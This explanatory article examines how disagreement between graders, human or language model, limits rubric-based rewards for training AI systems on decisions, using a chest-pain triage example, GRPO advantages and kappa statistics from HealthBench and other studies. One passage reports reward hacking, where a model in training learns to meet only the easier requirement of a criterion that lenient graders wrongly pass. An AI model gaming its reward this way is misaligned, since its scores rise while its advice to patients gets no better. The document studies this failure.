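# How grader disagreement limits rubric-based rewards for AI decisions

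## Grading decisions by rubric and training on the grades

Developers use rubric-based rewards to train AI systems on tasks that have no checkable answer. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can test the output, as with arithmetic or computer code. The model produces many outputs, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. No program can test medical advice or most decisions this way, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good output, usually with weights. A grader scores each output against the rubric, and the score becomes the reward. The grader can be a person, but during training it is usually another language model. Two graders using the same rubric often disagree about the same output, in which case the reward depends on who graded it.

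### Good decisions and good outcomes

Luck makes the result of a decision an unreliable measure of its quality, even though most decisions eventually have a result that could be scored. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* gives the example of someone who applies for a job they badly want and doesn't get it. Applying was still the right decision, and the same person should apply again next time. It also gives the reverse case, in which a person saves nothing for years and then inherits money the day before a tree lands on their car. That person decided badly, but the inheritance spared them the consequences.

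Ronald Howard coined the phrase "decision analysis" for the engineering of good decisions, according to INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026). Training magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision* attributes to him the definition of a good decision as a logical one, given the decision-maker's uncertainties, values and preferences, and of a good outcome as one that is "profitable or otherwise highly valued". Under these definitions, whether a decision is good does not depend on its outcome.

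In poker, the right play is the one with the highest chance of winning. If that chance is 51%, a reward based on results would punish the right play 49% of the time. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (National Academies, 2026), which uses the poker example, treats judging decisions by their results as a cognitive bias called outcome bias. Over enough hands the better player comes out ahead, so results carry some information, but averaging out the luck takes many repeats of nearly the same decision. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker had enough information to learn the real probabilities.

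The obvious substitute is an answer key, made by asking experts which option was correct in each case. Helzner wanted one for a study of how language models triage insurance claims, but could not produce a credible one because asking experts was expensive and the key would have depended on which experts he asked. He instead measured whether a model's choices were consistent in the way expected-utility theory requires. This method needs no experts, but a decision-maker with bizarre beliefs can be perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't show that its decisions are good. In rubric grading, experts judge the decision itself by whether it used the available facts, considered the real options and reached a conclusion that follows. Decision quality, in this sense, is how good a decision was given what could be known when it was made, regardless of the outcome.

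Decision analysts have a standard list of what to look at in a decision. Howard's original basis for a decision had three parts, which Strategic Decisions Group's *The Clarity Test* gives as what we want, what we can do and what we know. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) extends the list to six. The frame specifies the problem, including what there is to decide. The alternatives are what one can do, the information is what one knows or believes but cannot control, and the values are what one hopes to achieve. Reasoning combines these into a best choice, and commitment to action gets the choice carried out. According to INFORMS, commitment is on the list because practitioners noticed that knowing what to do is different from being committed to doing it, above all in large organisations, where people first have to settle their conflicts.

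In decision analysis, Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) has people rate each of the six elements from 0 to 100%, where 100% means further improvement would not be worth the effort. It takes the lowest rating as the quality of the decision, so a decision with five elements at 90% and one at 20% rates 20%, while the average would be 78%. AI trainers mostly add the scores instead.

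### A patient with chest pain

People already ask AI systems whether to go to an emergency department. Within weeks of releasing ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool's advice on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians classified each case independently and then agreed on a consensus level. They assigned new chest pain on exertion to "within 24–48 hours" and sudden tearing chest pain that spreads to the back to "emergency department". For half of the 60 vignettes in the main test, either of two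 neighbouring levels counted as correct.

The study's best-known result is that the tool recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies. That figure is based on four vignettes. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran those vignettes through six other models, without the original's variations in patient background, and could not reproduce the result consistently across models. The failure rate was 17% under the original prompt, which forced a letter answer, and 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in free text. In every free-text failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders had classified as "within 24–48 hours". The design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Still, graders must use judgment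 to decide what a piece of advice recommends, even before they assess whether it is good.

For example, a patient tells an AI system that since yesterday her chest has felt tight whenever she climbs the stairs. The decision is whether she should go to an emergency department. A grader scores the system's reply on six criteria, one for each element of decision quality. The criteria and weights are illustrative and not prescribed by any guideline.

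| Element | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Treats the question as how soon she needs to be seen | 1 |
| Alternatives | Sets out the real options: emergency department, a doctor within a day or two, waiting at home | 1 |
| Information | Asks about or uses the warning signs, including pain at rest and breathlessness | 3 |
| Values | Weighs the harm of a missed emergency against the cost of a needless visit | 1 |
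| Reasoning | Gives a recommendation that follows from the facts and the trade-off | 3 |
| Commitment | Ends in one clear instruction that she can act on | 1 |

Suppose the reply meets all six criteria and tells her to see a doctor the next morning. Its grade stays the same even if she has a heart attack that night. A reply that ignored what she said about her symptoms would get a low grade even if she turned out to be fine.

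Graders can reasonably disagree even about criteria that look precise. Suppose an answer says, "See a doctor tomorrow, but go to the emergency department at once if the pain comes on at rest." One grader will count this as one clear instruction because the patient knows what to do in either case. Another will count it as two instructions, which the patient must choose between by checking their own symptoms. Such answers are common. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text answers on their four emergency vignettes made escalation depend on something the patient had to check or report.

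### Turning verdicts into a reward

The usual formula is a weighted share of the criteria met. In the version of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader judges the criterion met and 0 if not. The chest-pain weights add up to 10, so a reply that misses only the values criterion earns 9/10 = 0.9. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

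Some rubrics also list faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives each fault a negative weight and adds the size of that weight to the answer's score if the answer avoids the fault. The reward stays between 0 and 1. For example, adding "states a diagnosis as certain" to the chest-pain rubric with a weight of −2 raises the total to 12. A reply that earned 9 points on the original criteria now gets 11/12 ≈ 0.92 if it avoids the fault and 9/12 = 0.75 if it commits it.

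The weighted sum penalizes both bad decisions and grading mistakes less than the weakest-link rule does. A reply whose recommendation contradicts its own facts fails on reasoning, but if it passes everything else, it still scores 0.7 under the weighted sum. Under the weakest-link rule it would score 0. Decision analysts would probably find 0.7 absurd. But when the verdicts are met or not met, the weakest-link rule also has a drawback, because a single mistaken "not met" lowers a perfect answer's score from 1 to 0. The same mistake lowers the weighted sum by 0.1 or 0.3.

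The choice of weights is fairly arbitrary. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, then set the weights for those labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighing to the grader. This did somewhat better overall in their tests, but you can't see which criterion produced the score.

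### Two routes from grades to training

The simplest way to use a rubric is to have the grader score every answer the model writes during training. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, graded all of them. Their rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria, so judging each criterion separately takes between 112 and 320 verdicts per prompt, and training uses thousands of prompts. Physicians cannot make that many judgments, so when every answer is graded, the grader is in practice a language model.

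The other route is to train a reward model. Graders score a fixed set of outputs once, and the model learns to predict the grades from the outputs. Its predictions then serve as the reward during training. Human experts can supply the grades, since the number of outputs is limited and training does not pause for grading. However, the reward model has to generalise to answers that no grader has seen, and it may rely on the wrong features. Gunjal and colleagues point out that reward models fitted to people's preferences tend to pick up on length, formatting and annotators' habits.

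With direct grading, a wrong verdict on an answer directly affects the training update from that answer. With a reward model, the wrong verdict is one data point among many, so isolated mistakes partly cancel out when the model is fitted. But if graders make the same mistake consistently, the reward model learns it as part of the standard.

### What GRPO does with the scores

Both Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The method samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and compares each with the rest of the group. In its usual form, the quantity that drives the update is the advantage

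$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

with $\bar r$ the mean reward of the group and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Here are four replies to the patient with chest pain. The last column shows what happens if the grader mistakenly passes reply 2 on information, even though the reply never mentions the warning signs.

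| Reply | Criteria it fails | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | values | 0.9 | +1.41 | +0.65 |
| 2 | information | 0.7 | 0 | +1.17 |
| 3 | frame, alternatives, commitment | 0.7 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 4 | reasoning, values, commitment | 0.5 | −1.41 | −1.43 |

With correct grades, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.141. Training pushes the model towards reply 1 and away from reply 4, and the two in the middle have no effect. The advantages depend only on the differences between rewards, so they stay the same if all four rewards rise by 0.1, or if a harder case or a stricter grader lowers all four by 0.3. If all four replies earn the same reward, whether 0.2 or 1.0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from this patient.

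A grader who is too generous does no damage here if the generosity is uniform, but does a lot if it varies from one reply to the next. After the single mistake, reply 2 has a reward of 1.0 and gets the strongest upward push in the group, so the model becomes more likely to advise a patient with chest pain without discussing the warning signs. Reply 3 now gets a downward push, although its grade has not changed.

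### Measuring disagreement

The plainest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. If they judge 100 replies on the information criterion and concur on 90, it is 90%. The weakness of this number is that two graders can agree a good deal by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines it,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

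where $P_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $P_e$ is the rate one would expect if each grader handed out verdicts at random while keeping to their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose each grader passes half of the 100 replies. By chance both would pass 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and both would fail 25%, so $P_e$ is 0.5, and an agreement rate of 90% gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. Now suppose most replies are good and each grader passes 90:

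| | Grader 2: met | Grader 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: met | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Grader 1: not met | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The agreement rate is still 90%, but chance alone would now produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa drops to (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44. In a more extreme case, both graders pass 90 replies, only the first fails 5 and only the second fails another 5. They still agree on 90% of the replies but never agree that a reply is bad, and kappa is slightly below zero.

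Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and James lists an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when one verdict dominates. But when the grades are used as a reward, the low kappa seems to reflect a real problem rather than a defect in the formula. When nearly every reply passes, the differences in reward within a GRPO group come from the few that fail, and in the table above at least one grader fails 15 replies but both fail only 5 of them. The 85 replies that both graders pass raise the agreement rate but contribute almost nothing to training.

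The agreement rate and kappa can also be close. In one experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two language models sort free-text advice into the four levels of urgency, and reported 94.7% agreement with a kappa of 0.92. These figures imply that chance agreement was only about 33%, which is low because the answers were spread over several levels. A high agreement rate is therefore much more informative there than on a criterion that nine in ten answers satisfy.

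Kappa applies to categories. The corresponding measure for scores such as the reward is reliability, the share of the variance in scores that graders have in common, which is usually estimated with the intraclass correlation. Suppose the rewards for a large set of replies have a variance of 0.04, of which 0.024 comes from differences between replies that all graders see and 0.016 from differences peculiar to one grader on one reply. Reliability is then 0.024/0.04 = 0.6. A single grader's reward typically differs from the common view by about 0.13, the square root of 0.016, which is more than the weight of the values criterion.

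James separates versions of the intraclass correlation that measure absolute agreement from those that measure consistency. A grader who always scores 0.1 lower than a colleague reduces absolute agreement but not consistency. Since GRPO ignores a constant shift, consistency is the more relevant figure, provided the same grader scores the whole group. If a strict grader scores two of the four replies and a lenient one scores the other two, the shift becomes a difference between the replies' scores.

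All these measures compare graders with each other, so how well they detect errors depends on whether the errors are random or shared. Random errors, such as a slip of attention or a guess on a borderline case, are independent from one grader to the next. Shared errors are mistakes that several graders make in the same direction on the same cases. Suppose 100 replies ask about pain at rest but not about breathlessness, so all of them should fail the information criterion, and each of two graders wrongly passes 20. If the errors are random, both graders will be wrong on about 4 replies and both right on about 64, so they will agree on about 68%. If both tend to pass replies that cover half of what the criterion requires, they may pass the same 20. They would then agree on 100% of the replies, though each would still be wrong on 20.

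Mahmoud and colleagues found that language-model graders often mark a criterion with two requirements as met when the answer meets only one. A model in training can learn to meet the easier requirement and skip the other. This is a form of reward hacking, because the score rises without the advice improving.

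## How far graders agree about the quality of decisions

### Physicians judging other physicians

Physicians who review other physicians' decisions for errors and quality of care agree only modestly with one another. Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2019), in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, cite two summaries of this research. Goldman's meta-analysis found an average weighted kappa of 0.31. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that gives partial credit when two graders choose neighbouring points on a scale. A systematic review by Lilford and colleagues found kappas from 0.32 to 0.70, with higher values when reviewers used explicit criteria. These figures may be too high, because studies that find poor agreement are less likely to be published.

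Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, trained 30 physicians and had each of them read the same 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital. The physicians rated whether medical care had caused the bad outcome, and their overall kappa was 0.28. One physician blamed the care in 7% of cases and another in 68%, and there was no case in which all 30 blamed it. About 40% of all ratings blamed the care, so two physicians would agree by chance on 52% of cases, and a kappa of 0.28 corresponds to agreement on about 66%. Judging whether care caused an outcome is different from judging whether a decision was good, and may be harder.

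Reviewers can also agree on nearly every case and still disagree about most of the bad ones. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), experienced doctors with a day of training, written guidance and a structured form judged which deaths in English hospitals were avoidable. For the 486 deaths that two doctors reviewed, kappa was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). The doctors called only 3.6% of all deaths avoidable. If the same rate held among the 486, the two doctors agreed on about 96% of them, but when one called a death avoidable, the other agreed slightly less than half the time.

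Strahl and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to grading the decision. Nineteen physicians reviewed 20 medical reports on whether people claiming a disability pension could still work. The main criterion was whether the report's argument held together, and reviewers chose one of three verdicts: no gaps, gaps they could bridge, or gaps they could not bridge. The physicians had two days of training, in which they graded the same reports and discussed their differences. Even so, their agreement on the main criterion was only 0.39 on Kendall's W, which measures how similarly graders rank the same items on a scale from 0 to 1.

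### Experts judging AI answers

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations in which physicians wrote the rubrics and checked some of the AI answers against them. Its creators, Arora and colleagues, put agreement between physicians at 55 to 75%, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the 60,896 individual verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one answer, and 94% of the cases have exactly two graders.

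The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of their verdicts and split on 22.5% of the cases. Counted by pairs of graders, which allows for the few cases with more than two, the disagreement rate is 0.22. Two graders who each passed 77% of cases at random would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of them. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the two rates:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{0.22}{0.354} \approx 0.38$$

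This value was calculated from the published figures. The 78% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because most of it comes from the high pass rate.

A second figure for HealthBench supports this one, although it needs converting first. Many studies of AI answers report macro-F1 instead of kappa. For the verdict "met", F1 is the number of cases that both graders marked as met, divided by the average number that each marked as met. Macro-F1 is the mean of this and the same figure for "not met". If both graders pass the same share $p$ of cases, the two figures are

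$$F_{\text{met}} = p + \kappa(1-p), \qquad F_{\text{not met}} = (1-p) + \kappa p$$

and their mean is simply $(1+\kappa)/2$. A macro-F1 of 0.5 is therefore what chance would produce, and one of 0.7 means a kappa of only 0.4. On a random sample of 3,000 HealthBench examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives a macro-F1 of 0.681 between physicians, which converts to a kappa of 0.36. (GPT-4.1, the language model that does HealthBench's routine grading, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.)

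The 55 to 75% range may be macro-F1 written as a percentage. Borgohain and Mariathas report that macro-F1 between physicians runs from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes, whereas the plain agreement rate is at least 70% in each of its seven groups of questions. If the range is macro-F1, kappa runs from about 0.14 on the worst theme to 0.46 on the best.

Outside medicine, the best-known figure comes from OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experts in each occupation compare an AI system's work with a human professional's, without labels, and say which was better or call it a tie. A comparison took over an hour on average. The score $H$ is 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two experts is

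$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

averaged over the comparisons. If one expert prefers the AI's work and the other calls it a tie, they count as half agreeing. On this measure, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. The 71% is therefore not the share of cases on which two experts gave the same verdict.

Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa a poor fit for scores with ties, but the effect of chance is easy to bound. Two experts scoring at random from the same distribution would agree at least 50% of the time on this measure, so the chance-corrected agreement is at most (0.708 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.42. If all three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 56% and the corrected figure 0.34. GDPval's experts also weighed style and formatting and did not use a rubric, so the figure is only weak evidence of how far graders agree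 about decisions, though it is close to HealthBench's.

Agreement in GDPval was highest for the less capable models, because experts could more easily tell their work from a professional's. This is a problem for training with GRPO, where graders would probably agree less about which answer is best, because the answers in a group are usually more alike than a weak model's report and a professional's.

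### What the HealthBench physicians disagreed about

To find out where the disagreement comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted a model that splits the variance of the verdicts into three parts. Differences between criteria, some of which are easier to meet than others, accounted for 15.8% of the variance. Differences between physicians, some of whom are more lenient, accounted for 2.4%. The residual, which covers everything else, accounted for 81.8%.

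Their model has no term for the case, so its residual mixes real differences between answers with physicians' disagreement about them. If one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, every physician will say so, but the difference still goes into the residual. They therefore overstate the noise in the physicians' judgment when they read the whole residual as noise.

The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance in verdicts comes from disagreement between graders. When two graders disagree, their verdicts are 0 and 1, which have a sample variance of 0.5. This happens in 22% of pairs, so disagreement contributes 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11 to the variance. The total variance is 0.181, so disagreement accounts for about 61% of it, including the 2.4% that comes from leniency.

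| Source of variance | Fitted model | With the residual split (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 16% |
| Physician's leniency | 2.4% | 2% |
| Residual | 81.8% | 23% real differences between cases, 59% disagreement about individual cases |

The part on which physicians agree is 16 + 23 = 39%, which is the reliability of a single physician's verdict. This is close to the kappa of 0.38 because the two statistics measure almost the same thing when verdicts are either met or not met.

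Even 39% somewhat overstates the agreement that GRPO training can use. All answers in a group face the same criteria, so the 16% that comes from some criteria being easier than others cannot help tell the answers apart. Without it, the shared part is 23 out of 84, or about 0.27.

*Profiling quality of care* reports a variance analysis that does include a term for the case. Physicians rated the care recorded in patients' files on a six-point scale. Differences between the files accounted for 46% of the variance for high blood pressure and for diabetes, 26% for chronic lung disease and 16% for acute illness. HealthBench's 39% is within this range. Differences in the reviewers' general leniency accounted for 9 to 30%, much more than in HealthBench. A rating on a specific criterion is probably less affected by how strict the grader is than an overall rating.

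Physicians in HealthBench differ so little in leniency that replacing the strictest and most lenient would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being applied explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their disagreement rates. A statistical model that used the full text of the question, answer and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

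Two factors did affect disagreement, and the first was the quality of the answer. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where nearly all the verdicts were "met", but on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half were. Part of this gap arises because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same verdicts, so a case with a divided vote necessarily has a middling score. A smaller effect remained when they left out the verdict in question. In a study they cite, pathologists showed a similar pattern. Their readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% for borderline abnormal cells.

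Graders also disagreed more often when the prompt lacked information. Physicians had separately labelled HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them, and Borgohain and Mariathas could match these labels to 8,526 cases. Graders split on 13.2% of cases where the prompt contained no uncertainty and on 28.0% where it was ambiguous or left out relevant context, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. They split on 13.4% where the only uncertainty came from unsettled medical evidence, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

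This is surprising, since one would expect experts to disagree most where medicine has no settled answer. Perhaps they can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer admits it. When context is missing, each grader has to guess the missing details. Suppose the patient with chest tightness never says whether it also comes on at rest. One grader assumes it doesn't and accepts "see a doctor tomorrow", while another worries that it does and wants her sent to the emergency department. Physicians split on 25.8% of HealthBench's cases about emergency referrals, somewhat more than average.

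Developers can fix missing context by writing fuller prompts, but this would reduce disagreement only a little. The uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and nothing else that Borgohain and Mariathas tried explained more than a small part of it.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from graders' own inconsistency. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked at the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's recommendations for systematic treatment decisions*, by contrast, six cancer specialists scored ChatGPT-4's treatment strategies twice, and their two sets of scores had a median intraclass correlation of 0.95. Those specialists also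 agreed well with each other, at 0.73 to 0.81.

### Why some studies find much higher agreement

Several studies of graders with detailed rubrics report kappas of 0.6 or more, including for decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 92 physicians, half of them with help from GPT-4, answered open questions about how to manage five patients. Such questions have no single right answer. For instance, a lung nodule may call for an immediate biopsy in a patient who is unlikely to come back, and for repeat scans in one with a short life expectancy. Two graders scored each of 400 sets of answers, 25 of which GPT-4 had written alone. They agreed on 82% of the sets, with a pooled kappa of 0.80 and kappas for individual patients from 0.58 to 0.90.

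This is about twice HealthBench's kappa, but the graders had less to decide. A panel of five experts had already settled which answers were reasonable for each patient and how many points each earned, so the graders mostly had to check whether a response contained the listed answers. They had also practised on ten other people's responses and settled their differences. Wrong answers lost no points, and two total scores counted as a disagreement only if they differed by more than 10%.

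Results in law and finance are similar. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from professionals, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate, together with rubrics of 10 to 30 criteria. Two experts graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks and agreed with a kappa of 0.589. Each criterion had to test one thing and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. For example, one criterion counts it as a fault if the answer discusses a particular, irrelevant section of the US tax code. A grader only has to check whether the section appears, because whoever wrote the rubric has already decided that it is irrelevant.

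With such a rubric, the rubric's author makes the judgment instead of the grader, so agreement between graders no longer shows whether experts agree about that judgment. Akyürek and colleagues asked another expert to review the finished rubrics, and that expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria. But accepting someone else's criterion is easier than arriving at it independently. Two lawyers writing rubrics for the same question might well produce different ones.

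Detailed rubrics don't guarantee high agreement. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical AI answers, two separate groups of physicians, 135 in all, applied the same rubrics to answers from 23 models. The groups agreed less about some models than others, mainly because of a minority of cases with very poor agreement. For Claude Opus 4.6, agreement measured by macro-F1 was below 0.6 in 28.6% of cases, compared with 5.3 to 6.5% for the three models on which physicians agreed most. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians who judged AI reasoning about hospital patients reached kappas of 0.66 to 0.75.

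Studies are hard to compare because their graders, answers and measures all differ, so it is more informative to compare how the same graders answered different questions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares each physician's verdicts with a reference based on two colleagues, separately for each kind of criterion. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct and how difficult the questions were. Strahl and colleagues used 22 narrower criteria besides their main one. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated AI-written health summaries on several dimensions. Since the measures differ, the figures below are comparable only within a row.

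| Study | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (kappa, converted from macro-F1) | Calculation is right: 0.92 | Clinical recommendation is right: 0.62 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa) | Answer is correct: 0.60 | Question is difficult: 0.21 |
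| Strahl and colleagues (Kendall's W) | Report uses the standard form: 0.89 | Report evaluates how the illness limits work: 0.09 |
| *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (intraclass correlation) | Summary is relevant: 0.65 | Summary is justifiable: −0.09 |

Graders agree most when they can look something up or recalculate it, and less when they must judge whether a conclusion was warranted. The criterion "justifiable" is close to what decision quality means, and the four physicians showed no measurable agreement on it.

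Two of the higher figures are too high to apply to a single grader. The evidence-traceable benchmark compared physicians with a reference that combined several colleagues' verdicts, which is more stable than one colleague's verdict. The 0.65 for relevance applies to the average of four physicians' ratings, and the figure for one physician is only about 0.32.

A kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 is a realistic assumption for a single grader judging whether a decision was good. That may be somewhat low for graders who have trained together on a detailed rubric, since the physicians in the evidence-traceable benchmark had higher agreement even on clinical recommendations. When graders only check whether an answer contains something specific, 0.6 to 0.8 is reasonable. The chest-pain rubric has both kinds of criteria. Whether the reply includes a question about pain at rest is almost a factual check,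 but graders must use judgment to decide whether its recommendation follows from the facts and the trade-off, a criterion worth three of the ten points.

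## What agreement says about a grader's error, and what it hides

A kappa of 0.38 shows how far physicians concur with each other, but a developer who wants to train on their grades needs to know how often they are wrong. These are different questions, since graders can agree on a mistake. Getting from agreement to error takes three assumptions:

1. Every case has a right verdict.
2. The graders are interchangeable, meaning that they make each kind of mistake equally often.
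3. Their mistakes are independent. Among cases with the same right verdict, one grader's mistake does not make the other's more likely.

Under these assumptions, a short calculation gives a single grader's error rate, but none of the assumptions holds exactly when people or language models grade decisions. When graders tend to make mistakes on the same decisions, the calculation underestimates their error rate.

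### From agreement to accuracy

In the simplest case, a grader gives the right verdict with probability $a$, on good and bad outputs alike. There are only two verdicts, so two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 71% gives an accuracy of (1 + √0.42) / 2, or about 0.82. Each grader is therefore wrong on about 18% of cases, although the two disagree on 29%. Disagreement is more common than error because a mistake by either grader alone causes it.

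The equation has a second solution, 0.18, because graders who are wrong 82% of the time agree as often as graders who are right 82% of the time. Choosing the higher figure means assuming that graders do better than chance. That assumption is generally safe for physicians, but not on a criterion that most of them misread.

### Why the same agreement fits very different graders

Most graders are not equally accurate on good and bad outputs. Youden's index, or $J$, is a better summary of such a grader. It is the rate at which the grader passes good outputs minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1, and one that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate has a $J$ of 0.

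Grading also multiplies a real difference between two AI systems by $J$. If one system produces 10 percentage points more good outputs than the other, a grader with a $J$ of 0.6 will show a gap of 6 points. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which analyses language-model graders this way, points out that this rescaling requires the grader to be equally accurate on both systems. If the grader passes a larger share of one system's bad outputs than of the other's, the comparison is biased, and grading more outputs does not remove the bias.

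To link $J$ to kappa, count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Let $\pi$ be the share of outputs that are truly good, and $f$ the rate at which a grader passes bad ones. The grader then passes a good output with probability $f + J$ and a bad one with probability $f$. If mistakes are independent, two graders' verdicts move together only because both respond to the true quality of the output. Their covariance is therefore the variance of this pass probability:

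$$\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2) = \pi(1-\pi)J^2$$

If each grader passes a share $p$ of all outputs, each grader's verdicts have a variance of $p(1-p)$. Kappa is the covariance divided by this variance:

$$\kappa = J^2\,\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p(1-p)}$$

When graders pass about as many outputs as are truly good, the fraction is close to 1 and kappa is about $J^2$. HealthBench's kappa of 0.38 then corresponds to a $J$ of about 0.62.

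However, nobody knows what share of HealthBench's cases truly met their criterion. The physicians passed 77% and agreed on 78%, and several quite different kinds of grader would produce both figures:

| Assumption about the graders | Outputs truly good | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never fail a good output | 56% | 100% | 48% | 0.52 | 79% |
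| They pass as many outputs as are truly good | 77% | 91% | 30% | 0.62 | 86% |
| They are equally accurate on good and bad outputs | 86% | 87% | 13% | 0.75 | 87% |
| They never pass a bad output | 90% | 86% | 0% | 0.86 | 87% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in the last three rows, but the share of bad outputs that graders pass ranges from zero to almost half across the whole table. Agreement figures cannot show which row is right.

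The little evidence on language-model graders suggests that they err towards leniency. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models a grader as giving the right verdict with one probability, which equals $J$, and otherwise passing the answer with a second probability. The second probability was well above 0.5 for most of the graders, so their mistakes were mostly wrongful passes. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, the two probabilities were 0.66 and 0.99, so it passed nearly every correct answer and about 34% of the wrong ones. The graders tested are old, and one of them, JudgeLM-7B, erred towards strictness.

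### A ceiling on validity

In all four rows of the table, the correlation between a grader's verdict and the right verdict is $\sqrt{\kappa}$, or about 0.62. This is a special case of a bound from classical test theory, the standard statistical theory of test scores.

Suppose a score $X$ is the sum of a part $T$ that all graders share and a random error that differs from one grader to the next. Reliability, $\rho$, is the variance of $T$ divided by the variance of $X$. The random error has nothing to do with true quality $Q$, so the score can only correlate with quality through the shared part:

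$$\text{corr}(X, Q) = \text{corr}(T, Q)\,\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho}$$

A single HealthBench verdict has a reliability of about 0.39, so its correlation with true quality is at most 0.62. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, where the estimated reliability is only about 0.27, so the correlation is at most 0.52.

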